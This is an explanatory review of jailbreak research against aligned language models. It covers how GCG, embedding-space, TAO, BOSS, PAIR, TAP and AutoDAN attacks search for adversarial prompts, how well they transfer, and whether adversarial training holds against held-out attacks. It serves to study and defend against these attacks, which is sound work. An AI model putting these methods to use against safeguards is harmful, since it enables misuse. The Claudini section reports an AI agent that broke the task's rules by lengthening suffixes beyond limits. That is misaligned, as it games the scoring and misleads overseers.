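# Adversarial prompts against aligned language models, and whether defences hold against attacks they were not trained on

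## Aligned models, adversarial prompts and the question of transfer

Companies that offer large language models as assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for working malware or help with a fraud. Researchers in this field call a model with this training *aligned*, in the narrow sense that it is helpful and refuses harmful requests. An *adversarial prompt*, commonly called a jailbreak, is an input meant to make an aligned model do something it was trained to refuse. People have written prompts that succeed, and since 2023 search algorithms have found such prompts automatically.

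Developers can respond by training the model on the prompts that worked. It is much less clear whether this also protects the model against prompts found by other methods. This matters a lot because defenders can train only on attacks they know how to produce.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model takes in and produces text as *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries or more. Each token enters the model as a *one-hot vector*, a list with a one in that token's position and zeros everywhere else. The one-hot vector selects the token's *embedding*, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers, and the rest of the computation uses the embeddings. The model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends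 it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

A *loss* is a number that an optimiser is designed to minimise. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to some target text. Suppose developers have trained a model to refuse requests for pancake recipes, a harmless stand-in for a forbidden topic. Given a plain request, the model might assign probability 0.02 to "Sure" as the first token of its reply and 0.5 to "here" as the second. The product is 0.01, so the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If another wording of the request raises the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.9, the product is 0.54 and the loss falls to about 0.6. The attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues,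 2023) uses this kind of loss, with an agreeable opening as the target text. The reasoning is that a model that has begun to agree will probably continue.

The *gradient* of a loss is a list of slopes, one for each number the loss depends on. Each slope is how fast the loss would change if that number moved a little. In training, those numbers are the model's weights, and the optimiser nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can leave the weights alone and take the gradient with respect to the input. The mathematics is the same, but weights can move by any amount, while text can only change from one token to another, and a small step away from the embedding of "cat" does not arrive at any word. Someone with access to the model's internals can still take that step, called an *embedding-space perturbation*, and feed in a vector that matches no real text. Some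 defences use these perturbations in training.

In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from the internet, much of it objectionable. Developers then fine-tune the model, for instance by having people compare pairs of replies and making the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. According to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), such procedures often give the model a refusal mechanism, with which it identifies harmful requests and declines them. The model may still be able to write the harmful text after fine-tuning, which is why Zou and colleagues speak of a "repair" after the fact.

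Some of the evidence for that picture comes from harmful requests sent without an adversarial prompt. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 such requests 100 times to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, at the default randomness setting of a common program for running such models. A *judge* (a second model that scores whether a reply is harmful) counted the attempt as a success for half of the requests. The figure is rough, because nobody had validated that judge and some of the replies were incoherent. But it fits the idea that training lowers the probability of compliance without taking it to zero, and that an adversarial prompt raises it again.

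### What an attacker looks for, and what an attacker can see

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the task as finding, for a harmful goal G, a prompt P such that a judge returns "true" when it compares the model's reply to P with G. P can be any sequence of tokens of any length, including fluent English, a translation or apparent gibberish. Success under this definition depends on the judge, and judges are often unreliable.

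An *attack family* is a group of attacks that search for prompts in the same way. Some families follow gradients, some use another language model to propose and revise prompts, some sample at random, and some rely on a person repeatedly trying prompts by hand. Attackers use many of the same methods for *prompt injection*, a related problem in which the user is innocent and a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

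Which search is possible depends on access. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, separate three levels:

- **White-box access.** The attacker has the architecture and the weights, can watch the internal states, and can compute any gradient.
- **Black-box access with output scores.** The attacker can send any input and sees the scores or probabilities that the model assigns to possible tokens, but nothing inside.
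- **Black-box access to text only.** The attacker sees the finished reply.

The step from the second level to the third hinders an attacker more than it may seem to. Suppose a change of wording lowers the loss in the pancake example from 4.6 to 4.3. The model still almost always refuses. An attacker who sees scores knows that the change helped and keeps it, while one who sees only text gets two refusals and can't tell which prompt came closer to succeeding.

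The US standards agency, NIST (2025), adds a gray-box category for partial knowledge, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. It also gives the usual reason for studying white-box attackers, which is that they represent the worst case, even though few real attackers know so much.

### Three things called transfer

A prompt found on one model may work on another. This is called *cross-model transfer*, and it limits how much keeping a model's weights secret can protect it. Zou and colleagues optimised strings of tokens on small open-weight models, then tried them on commercial systems that they could access only through text. The prompts succeeded on up to 84% of requests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and on 66% with PaLM-2, but on only 2.1% with Claude. The rate for the GPT models may be high partly because Vicuna, one of the open model families, was trained on ChatGPT's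 outputs.

A prompt may also carry over from one *request* to another. The same paper calls a string "universal" if a user can attach it to many different requests and get an answer to each. An attacker model generalises in the same sense if it learns to write prompts for one set of requests and can then write successful prompts for requests it was not trained on.

Both of these help the attacker, whereas *cross-attack transfer* is a property of a defence. A defence has it when the robustness a model gained by training against one attack also holds against a different one. Much defensive work assumes that it does. Nasr and colleagues describe the premise behind training on known attacks as the expectation that a diverse enough set of them will generalise to unseen ones. Testing this premise requires a *held-out attack*, one that played no part in building or tuning the defence, and the result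 depends on how much that attack differs from the ones that did. A second run of the same algorithm from a different starting point is technically new, and so is a role-play invented by a person that no algorithm would have reached, but a defence might well stop the first and not the second.

It is easy to measure the wrong kind of transfer. Suppose a team trains a new model, replays a stored collection of prompts that broke an older one, and finds that 95 of 100 now fail. This *static evaluation* shows that most of those prompts do not transfer to the new model. It does not show what would happen if someone searched for new prompts against that model, as an attacker would. Chao and colleagues point out that prompts carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate. A proper test requires an *adaptive attack*, which is tailored to the defence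 being tested.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard formulation of adversarial training comes from image recognition, where Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast it as a min-max problem. For a training set of n examples, the problem is

$$\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{d\in\mathcal{S}}\;L(w,\;x_i+d,\;y_i)$$

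Here w stands for the model's weights, xᵢ for the i-th input, such as a photograph, and yᵢ for its correct label. The attacker may add any change d from a permitted set 𝒮 and tries to increase L, the loss on the correct label. For each example, the inner step finds the permitted change that increases the loss most. The outer step adjusts the weights to make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. In practice, training alternates between attacking the current model and updating its weights on the changed inputs.

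If the inner maximum is small for every input, no permitted attack can succeed, including attacks that nobody has thought of. However, no practical algorithm is certain to find the maximum, so there may be a more damaging change than the one a particular attack finds. Training against attack A should therefore protect against attack B if B's inputs also lie inside 𝒮 and A comes close to the worst case in 𝒮. If either condition fails, the formula gives no guarantee against B.

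### What happened with image classifiers

According to NIST, two groups independently showed in 2013 that following a gradient could produce *adversarial examples*, images that look unchanged to a person but that a network assigns to the wrong class. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a version of the attack that takes little compute, shifts every pixel once by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. Networks trained on FGSM images learned to resist them. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a later attack, takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the image back within the permitted distance. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) notes that training on FGSM images was not enough to protect networks against PGD. Both attacks had the same set of permitted images, but FGSM had not been finding the ones that raised the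 loss most.

Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD comes close to finding the perturbation that most increases a network's loss. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the peaks it reached, though far apart, had very similar losses, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

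The following year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) independently tested nine defences from a single leading conference that were said to be secure against white-box attackers but had no formal proofs. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient, using a step with no usable slope, randomness, or a computation so deep that the slopes vanish or explode. This blocked attacks that follow gradients but did not remove the adversarial images. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one in part by substituting a smooth approximation for the step with no usable slope, averaging over the randomness or rewriting the problem in other variables.

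The remaining two defences were both forms of adversarial training. The PGD-trained network still classified 47% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, in line with its original claim. The other defence had prepared its strong adversarial examples in advance, on a different network, and used only single-step attacks during training. It classified 15% correctly, against changes half as large. Two defences are weak evidence, but they suggest, as the FGSM results did, that adversarial training holds up better when a strong attack keeps running against the current state of the model.

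Even that success was narrow. The permitted set limited only how much any single pixel could change, and Athalye and colleagues add that training only on such changes gives limited robustness when distortion is measured another way. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, likewise warns that adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee against novel kinds of attack. The 47% figure would also be unacceptable in a security system. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the small-perturbation problem a toy problem and describe it as still largely unsolved after a decade of work.

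An image attack has to stay close to an original image, but an adversarial prompt can be any text, so with language models the permitted set more or less disappears. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes an image model's output smoother around each input, whereas it restricts what a language model will produce. The inner search is also worse for language models. As of 2025, Nasr and colleagues found the automatic attacks slow and expensive, and expert humans routinely beat them, which was never true for images. So neither condition for transfer is easy to meet. Rando and colleagues report a more hopeful view, without endorsing it, that defending an aligned model might be the simpler task, because it only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context, while a classifier must get every image right.

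### Behaviour sets and scores

To compare attacks and defences, researchers need a common list of things that a model should refuse. HarmBench has 510 such *behaviours*, 400 in text alone and 110 with an image. Of the text behaviours, 200 are self-contained requests, 100 ask for copyrighted material and 100 come with a supporting document that makes the request specific. HarmBench sets aside 100 behaviours for development and keeps 410 for testing, and nobody may tune an attack or a defence on the test set. This split guards against overfitting to particular requests, but it doesn't ensure that the attacks in a test are new to the defence.

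JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, just over half of them original. It pairs each behaviour with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have illegally used donations for personal gain. The harmless requests test for *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would resist every attack but be useless.

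Nearly all this work uses the *attack success rate* (ASR) as its main measure. The ASR is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a reply that the judge counts as harmful within a stated number of tries. It depends heavily on how many tries are allowed. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent try. Over 90 tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%, although the attack itself has not improved.

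ASR treats each reply as a plain success or failure, and a reply can avoid refusing while containing nothing of use. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, therefore proposed a graded score, along with 313 forbidden prompts to use it on. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates from 1 to 5 how convincing (c) and how specific (s) it is. After rescaling so that the lowest ratings count as zero, the score is

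$$(1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8}$$

A refusal always scores 0, and so does a reply that complies but is entirely vague and unconvincing. A reply with r = 0, c = 4 and s = 3 scores 5/8, or 0.625. Some studies convert the score back into a success rate by setting a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues count any score above 0.5 as a success, which includes this reply but excludes one rated 3 on both c and s, which scores exactly 0.5.

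## How gradient-based attacks find adversarial prompts

The best-known gradient-based attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box search that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and appends an *adversarial suffix*, usually 20 tokens long. The suffix starts as meaningless filler. GCG changes it one token at a time, and the result normally reads as gibberish.

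### One step of GCG

GCG needs a target text whose probability it can raise. A complete harmful answer would make a poor target, because the model could give many other answers that are just as harmful and that it is more likely to write. Targeting only the word "Sure" has a different problem: a suffix could make that word likely by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke instead. Zou and colleagues settled on an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it. For the model trained to refuse pancake recipes, this might be "Sure, here is a pancake recipe". The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the opening. If x is the whole input, including the suffix, and the opening consists of the tokens t₁ to t_H, then

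$$L(x)=-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ln p\,(t_h\mid x,\,t_1,\dots,t_{h-1})$$

With 20 positions and, say, 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, about 640,000 other suffixes differ from the current one in a single token. Running the model on all of them at every step would take far too long, so GCG uses the gradient to choose which ones to try. Let eᵢ be the embedding of the token now at position i, and eᵥ the embedding of a possible replacement v. If the loss followed a straight line between these two points, the swap would change it by

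$$(e_v-e_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_i}L$$

GCG gets the same ranking of tokens from the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector at position i. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives that gradient's entry for token v as the dot product of eᵥ with the gradient at eᵢ. This differs from the predicted change by the same amount for every v. The more negative the entry, the more the swap should lower the loss.

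In the standard configuration, a step runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at every suffix position, with one backward pass through the model.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative entries.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlists, each of which changes one position.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 new suffixes to find its true loss.
5. Keep the suffix with the lowest true loss.

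The fourth step is necessary because the straight-line prediction is often wrong over a jump as long as a token swap.

Suppose the loss on the pancake opening is currently 2.0, so the model gives the opening a probability of about 0.14. At one position, three possible replacement tokens have gradient entries of −0.8, −0.5 and +0.3. For simplicity, let the current token's entry be 0, so that the predicted losses are 1.2, 1.5 and 2.3. GCG uses the gradient only to choose a shortlist, here the two tokens with entries −0.8 and −0.5. It then runs the model on both and finds true losses of 2.1 and 1.6. The token with the lowest predicted loss would slightly increase the true loss, so GCG chooses the other one, which raises the probability of the opening to about 0.20. The token with the entry +0.3 might have done better than either, but GCG never tries it.

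The published algorithm accepts the best of the 512 candidates even if all of them are worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

A standard run of 500 steps evaluates 256,000 candidates for one 20-token suffix, and these evaluations account for nearly all the computation. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), a search of similar size (800 steps of 256 candidates) on a model with 4 billion parameters took about an hour and a half on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU.

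None of GCG's ingredients was new in 2023. An earlier algorithm, AutoPrompt, also uses gradients to shortlist token swaps, but at each step it considers swaps at only one position, chosen in advance. Zou and colleagues gave both algorithms the same number of evaluations and asked them to make a model output an exact harmful string. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%. The gap was smaller when any reasonable attempt at the request counted as success, with GCG at 99% and AutoPrompt at 95% on Vicuna, and 56% and 45% on Llama-2.

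### One suffix for many requests and models

To find a universal suffix, GCG sums the losses for a set of requests, each with its own target opening. It also sums the gradients, after limiting the length of each so that no single request dominates. The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues found this more effective than starting with the whole set. The sums can also cover several models if they split text into the same tokens, because their gradients then have matching entries.

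Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It worked for 98% of them on Vicuna-7B and 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The Llama-2 result is odd because suffixes tailored to a single request had succeeded only 56% of the time on that model. A suffix that works on one request should be easier to find than one that works on 25, so the 56% probably reflects searches that got stuck more than the model's robustness.

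### Relaxing the choice of token

GCG needs so many evaluations because each position must hold a single token. *Continuous relaxation* removes that restriction during the search. Each position holds a weighted mixture of tokens, such as 60% "cup" and 40% "spoon", and ordinary gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps. At the end, the attacker has to replace each mixture with a single token. The method tends to fail at this step because a mixture can have a low loss even when none of its tokens does.

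Two relaxation methods that Zou and colleagues tested in 2023, PEZ and GBDA, never produced an exact target string. On individual harmful requests, they succeeded 11% and 4% of the time on Vicuna-7B and never on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Later methods try to reduce the damage done when optimised vectors are converted into tokens. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) adds a penalty to the loss so that the resulting tokens still work. Adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimisation (ADC) starts with broad mixtures of tokens and narrows them during the search. Several of the strongest algorithms of 2026 are built on ADC.

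### Attacks on the embeddings themselves

An attacker who runs the model on their own computer can skip the conversion back into text and use an embedding-space perturbation. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, append a few freely chosen vectors to the embeddings of the request and optimise them towards an agreeable opening. The update is

$$e^{\,t+1}=e^{\,t}-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_{e}L\right)$$

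where e stands for all the added vectors together and α is the step size. Every coordinate of every vector moves by α at each step, in whichever direction lowers the loss. Schwinn and colleagues also tried plain gradient descent, momentum and other common optimisers, and found this one the most stable. They set no limit on how far the vectors could travel, because they wanted the model's worst-case behaviour.

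The attack is orders of magnitude faster than GCG and almost always succeeds. When Schwinn and colleagues prompted the model repeatedly during the search and counted any success, vectors tailored to a single request succeeded on 100% of requests for every model except Vicuna, where a single added vector reached 99.4%. On Llama-2-7B, the rate was 68.5% when they counted only the first time the target opening appeared. One set of vectors optimised on half of the requests also worked on nearly all of the other half, again counting any success. They mainly measured success by the absence of stock refusal phrases, which is a weak test, but a separate classifier also rated most models' replies as significantly more toxic under attack.

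The method is a practical threat only to models with open weights, because nobody can type these vectors into a chatbot. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) adds that the vectors do not carry over directly to another model, since each has its own embedding space. Someone with the weights could also fine-tune the refusals away. Schwinn and colleagues compared fine-tuning with the embedding attack on Llama-2 and found that the attack took less computation and was at least as successful. The attack can also help show what a model still contains. When they used it on a version of Llama-2 that had been fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter, the model revealed much more than it did in answer to direct questions. Because the search takes so little computation, defenders can run it inside a training loop, where GCG would be slow.

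### An agreeable opening is only a proxy

All these attacks minimise the loss on a target opening for the model's response, so a low loss means only that the model will probably begin that way. Xu and colleagues describe two ways the attack can still fail. The model may produce the opening and then refuse, or it may continue with something that looks like compliance but is harmless, such as code that names a dangerous function but implements a safe one.

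Their attack, TAO-Attack, changes the loss to deal with both. It first collects some of the model's refusals, then adds a term that penalises a refusal r after the target opening T:

$$L_1=-\ln p\,(T\mid x)+\alpha\,\ln p\,(r\mid x,\,T)$$

Here α is a weight, which they set to 0.2. Minimising L₁ makes the opening more likely and a refusal after it less likely. Once the model reliably gives the opening, the penalty switches from stored refusals to whatever harmless continuation the model has just produced. This loss pushes the search away from particular unwanted replies, but it still doesn't describe a harmful answer, so the attacker needs a judge to tell whether the result is harmful.

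The new loss made the attack much more successful and faster. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded 55% of the time and took 702 steps on average when its target response included a statement that the output was harmful. This template comes from I-GCG, an improved version of GCG. A better way of ranking tokens raised the success rate to 65% and cut the average to 620 steps. Replacing the template with the refusal penalty then raised the success rate to 100% and cut the average to 261 steps, and adding the penalty on harmless continuations cut it to 243. Because the change from 65% to 100% came from both removing the template and adding the refusal penalty, some of the gain may be due to removing a template that was hindering the attack.

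The proxy causes a further problem when a single suffix must work on many requests. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breadth Beats Depth* that the loss on an opening stays above zero even after the model has begun to comply. Averaging the loss over requests therefore keeps rewarding progress on requests the suffix has already broken, while the difficult ones get too little attention.

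### Better use of the same budget

Xu and colleagues' TAO-Attack changes how GCG ranks tokens for its shortlist. GCG ranks them by the predicted drop in loss, which is the length of the gradient, times the distance to the new token's embedding, times the cosine of the angle between the jump and the downhill direction. A distant token can therefore rank highly even if it lies mostly off to one side. If the gradient has length 1, a token at distance 3 with a cosine of 0.3 has a predicted drop of 0.9, so GCG ranks it above a token at distance 1 with a cosine of 0.8, whose predicted drop is 0.8. TAO-Attack makes its shortlist by cosine alone and uses the predicted drop only afterwards, when it samples from the shortlist. With this change and the new loss, it succeeded on 92% of requests for Llama-2-7B-Chat, against 68% for I-GCG, and on 100% against 80% for Mistral-7B. It started from a fixed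 suffix and ran for up to 1,000 steps of 256 candidates each. Its steps took slightly longer than I-GCG's, but it needed about half as many on Llama-2 and about a fifth as many on Mistral.

BOSS, a method by Xiao and colleagues, leaves the steps themselves unchanged but replaces one search of 500 steps with ten searches of 30, then continues the four most promising suffixes for 50 steps each. It chooses suffixes by how many requests have a low loss, the average loss, and the average loss over the harder half. With 128 candidates per step, BOSS raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 43.7% to 78.7% and cut the search time from 471 minutes to 195.

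These figures warrant caution. The input template explicitly tells the model to start with the target opening, so the suffix isn't solely responsible for the results. Both versions make 500 updates with 128 candidates, so the large saving in time is hard to explain. The standard deviations in a results table for a second source model are placeholders, according to its caption. The basic idea is still plausible, since a greedy search can't undo a bad early choice.

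The position of the tokens also matters, although no position is best everywhere. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG with the tokens before the request and after it, on 100 requests and five models of about 7 billion parameters. Placing them before the request raised the success rate on Qwen2.5 from 45% to 60%, but lowered it on Mistral from 94% to 71%. The paper also reports higher rates when each finished string is tried in both places, such as a rise from 83% to 99% on Vicuna, but this gives the attacker two attempts per request, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Hofer and colleagues made a fairer comparison, with 30 tokens in every arrangement, for prompt injection against an AI agent. On Qwen3-4B, placing 15 tokens on each side of the hidden instruction succeeded about 14% of the time, compared with 8% for all 30 in front and 3% for all 30 behind.

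GCG uses the gradient only to suggest candidates, so a rough gradient may be good enough. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) skip the backward pass and estimate the gradient from the model's internal state, using a linear regression fitted beforehand on examples from the same model. GCG still checks every candidate against the true loss. With a small budget of 25 steps, a shortlist of 64 tokens per position and a ten-token suffix, success rates on HarmBench hardly changed. They were 50.9% with predicted gradients and 49.4% with exact ones on Qwen2.5-3B, 19.4% and 17.2% on Llama-2-7B, and 4.4% and 5.0% on Qwen3-4B. Successes per second roughly doubled.

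The same shortcut worked less well for embedding attacks, which have no such check. For a single-step attack on Qwen3-4B, it cut the success rate from 12.6% to 6.8%, but the attack ran so much faster that it produced six times as many successes per second.

Hofer and colleagues ran GCG on Qwen3-4B with the same settings but chose the replacement tokens at random instead of using the gradient. The attack succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% with gradients. They tested one small model on two sets of agent tasks, and the difference could be noise. But the result suggests that much of GCG's success comes from checking hundreds of candidates against the true loss at every step. An attacker can do that without the weights if the system reveals enough of its output probabilities.

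### Algorithms designed by an AI agent

By 2026, researchers had developed more than 30 methods based on GCG, and *Claudini* (2026) describes an attempt to have an AI agent improve on all of them. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in a coding tool, had the code and results of 33 existing methods and a script that scored any new method within a fixed amount of computation. It wrote algorithms to search for adversarial prompts, not the prompts themselves. In each of about a hundred cycles, it read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm and ran it.

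One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the model classified a harmful request as safe, which is a step towards misuse but does not itself produce a harmful answer. The agent developed its algorithms on a single request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others, using 30-token suffixes and 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per attack. The best algorithm succeeded on 80% of the requests, and one from a second, independent run of the agent succeeded on 75%. The best existing method, I-GCG, succeeded on 47.5%.

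TAO, which had beaten I-GCG on Llama-2, reached only 30% in *Claudini*'s comparison. *Claudini* uses the plain loss on a target text, so it may leave out the refusal penalty that had contributed most to TAO's earlier results. Either way, an improvement on one model with one objective may not hold with another model or objective.

The other main experiment tested whether an algorithm that does better on one task also does better on others. The agent developed algorithms for making three models of about 7 billion parameters output ten random tokens, a task with no harmful content. The researchers then used these algorithms against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model adversarially trained against prompt injection, to try to make it output one harmless word instead of answering a user's instruction. With 20-token suffixes and 10¹⁸ operations, the best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test instructions. The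 strongest existing method reached 82%, even after an automatic tuner had optimised its settings. The algorithm transferred to the new task and model, but every attack on the 70B model still needed that model's weights.

Most of the progress came from combining and tuning existing methods. The best algorithms for random targets combined ADC with a gradient-rescaling method from another attack. The few new ideas were mostly ways to get a search improving again after it had stalled. Without the library of earlier methods, the agent's best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12. The agent also cheated once it stopped finding real improvements. For example, it made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, which lowered the training loss but did not help on new targets.

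These results suggest that when a defence is tested with GCG at its default settings, some of its apparent robustness may come from poor tuning of the attack. An attacker with the same access could overcome that robustness by having an agent improve the attack. *Claudini* proposes that surviving this kind of automated attack should be the minimum standard for a credible defence.

### Moving a suffix to another model

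Zou and colleagues reported high rates of cross-model transfer to commercial systems when they counted a request as broken if any of several suffixes worked. The better of two suffixes found on Vicuna models alone succeeded on about 34% of requests for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Adding two more open models to the search raised the rate on GPT-3.5 to 47% but lowered it on GPT-4 to 29%. Transfer also peaked partway through a run and then declined while the loss on the source models was still falling, a sign that the suffix was overfitting to them.

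Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They also measured how much each suffix increased the share of harmful replies. Suffixes optimised on the same source models that Zou and colleagues had used produced an average increase of zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one of the Starling models, even though the test requests were the ones used to optimise the suffixes. Suffixes did not transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2 in either direction. Some searches failed even on the model used to optimise the suffixes. On Llama-2-13B, the average increase was just 4 percentage points.

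All the models that resisted had received safety training based on preferences between replies. Models that had only learned to imitate safe replies were much easier to attack, even when they reliably refused plain requests. Meade and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method, but the preference-trained group included only three model families, so other differences between developers could explain part of it. Eddoubi and colleagues found a similar split two years later. Strings optimised on other models worked on Vicuna for 52% to 73% of requests, with two attempts each, and on Llama-2 for at most 1%.

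Hofer and colleagues provide the most useful recent figures, from simulated agent tasks such as handling email and bank payments. They optimised prompt injections on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models, using 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. They kept only searches that had succeeded at least once on Qwen3-4B, so an attacker who could not select in this way would have lower success rates.

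| Model under attack | Injection optimised for one task | Injection optimised for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The injections kept about a third to three quarters of their effect within the Qwen family, even on models many times larger, but lost almost all of it on models from other families.

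It is unclear whether better search algorithms make suffixes transfer more reliably between models. Suffixes that TAO-Attack found on Vicuna-7B worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on only 8% for GPT-4 Turbo and 4% for Gemini 2 Flash. Xiao and colleagues report much better transfer, including a 56.7% success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with suffixes found on Llama-2. But they also gave the target model a plain instruction to start its reply with the agreeable opening, and they do not report how often that instruction works without a suffix.

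## How attacks without gradients find adversarial prompts

Suffixes optimised on one model often fail on another, so an attacker who cannot see a system's weights usually has to search against that system directly. Since 2023, researchers have published many ways to do this without the target's gradients. Most need only the text of the target's replies, and most produce readable sentences rather than gibberish like GCG's.

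### An attacker model that revises its prompts

A person who writes jailbreaks by hand reads each refusal, thinks about what went wrong and tries again. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, gave this job to a second language model. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model, which has been told the goal, writes a candidate prompt.
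2. The target model replies.
3. A judge decides whether the reply achieves the goal.
4. If it does not, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, assesses what to improve and writes a new prompt.

The attacker model keeps the whole history, but the target receives each prompt without the earlier ones. The judge returns only yes or no, so the attacker model has only the wording of the target's refusal and what it learned about persuasion in training to guide its changes. The attacker model's instructions steer it towards logical argument, appeals to authority or role-play.

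Chao and colleagues got good results from many short attempts, and settled on running PAIR in 30 parallel streams of at most three prompts each, for up to 90 queries. This suggests that PAIR succeeds more by trying different ideas than by refining any one of them. On JailbreakBench, it succeeded for 88% of behaviours on Vicuna-13B, 48% on GPT-4, 4% on Llama-2-7B and none on Claude 2.1. A successful attack on Vicuna took ten queries on average, lasted about half a minute and cost less than three cents. The success rates are approximate, since the judge agreed with human labels only 76% of the time in a separate check.

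*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis et al., 2023) extends PAIR into a tree search called TAP. In each round, the attacker model writes four revisions of every remaining prompt, and an evaluator model deletes those that stray from the original request. In the pancake example, it would delete a question about the history of pancakes, which the target would answer willingly but without giving a recipe. The target replies to the prompts that are left, the evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10, and the ten highest-scoring prompts are kept for the next round. The search stops at the first full success or after ten rounds. PAIR is the special case of TAP with one revision per prompt and no deletions.

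On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded for 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries, and PAIR for 44% with 47.1. Without branching, TAP's success rate fell to 48%, even though Mehrotra and colleagues ran that version up to 40 times per request. Without the check for off-topic prompts, TAP's success rate fell to 72% and the number of queries more than doubled, partly because off-topic prompts can displace useful ones from the ten that TAP keeps. On Llama-2-7B, however, TAP's fluent prompts succeeded for only 4% of requests, compared with 54% for GCG's gibberish.

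### Genetic search over handwritten prompts

Two attacks from 2023 share the name AutoDAN. One, by Zhu and colleagues, uses gradients (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*). The other is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of prompts, recombines the best ones and repeats the process (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *AutoDAN*).

AutoDAN starts with a population of prompts made by rewording a jailbreak that people had already written and shared. A prompt's fitness is the log-probability that the target model gives to an agreeable opening of its reply, the same quantity that GCG tries to raise. At the word level, AutoDAN scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, then substitutes high-scoring words for their near-synonyms in other prompts. At the sentence level, it carries the fittest prompts over unchanged and picks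 parents for the rest, favouring fitter ones. Parents may swap sentences, and a language model rewords some of the results.

AutoDAN therefore needs no gradients, but it needs the probability of a chosen piece of text, which many commercial systems do not provide. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) describes a genetic search by Lapid and colleagues that looks for universal prompts using only the target's inputs and outputs.

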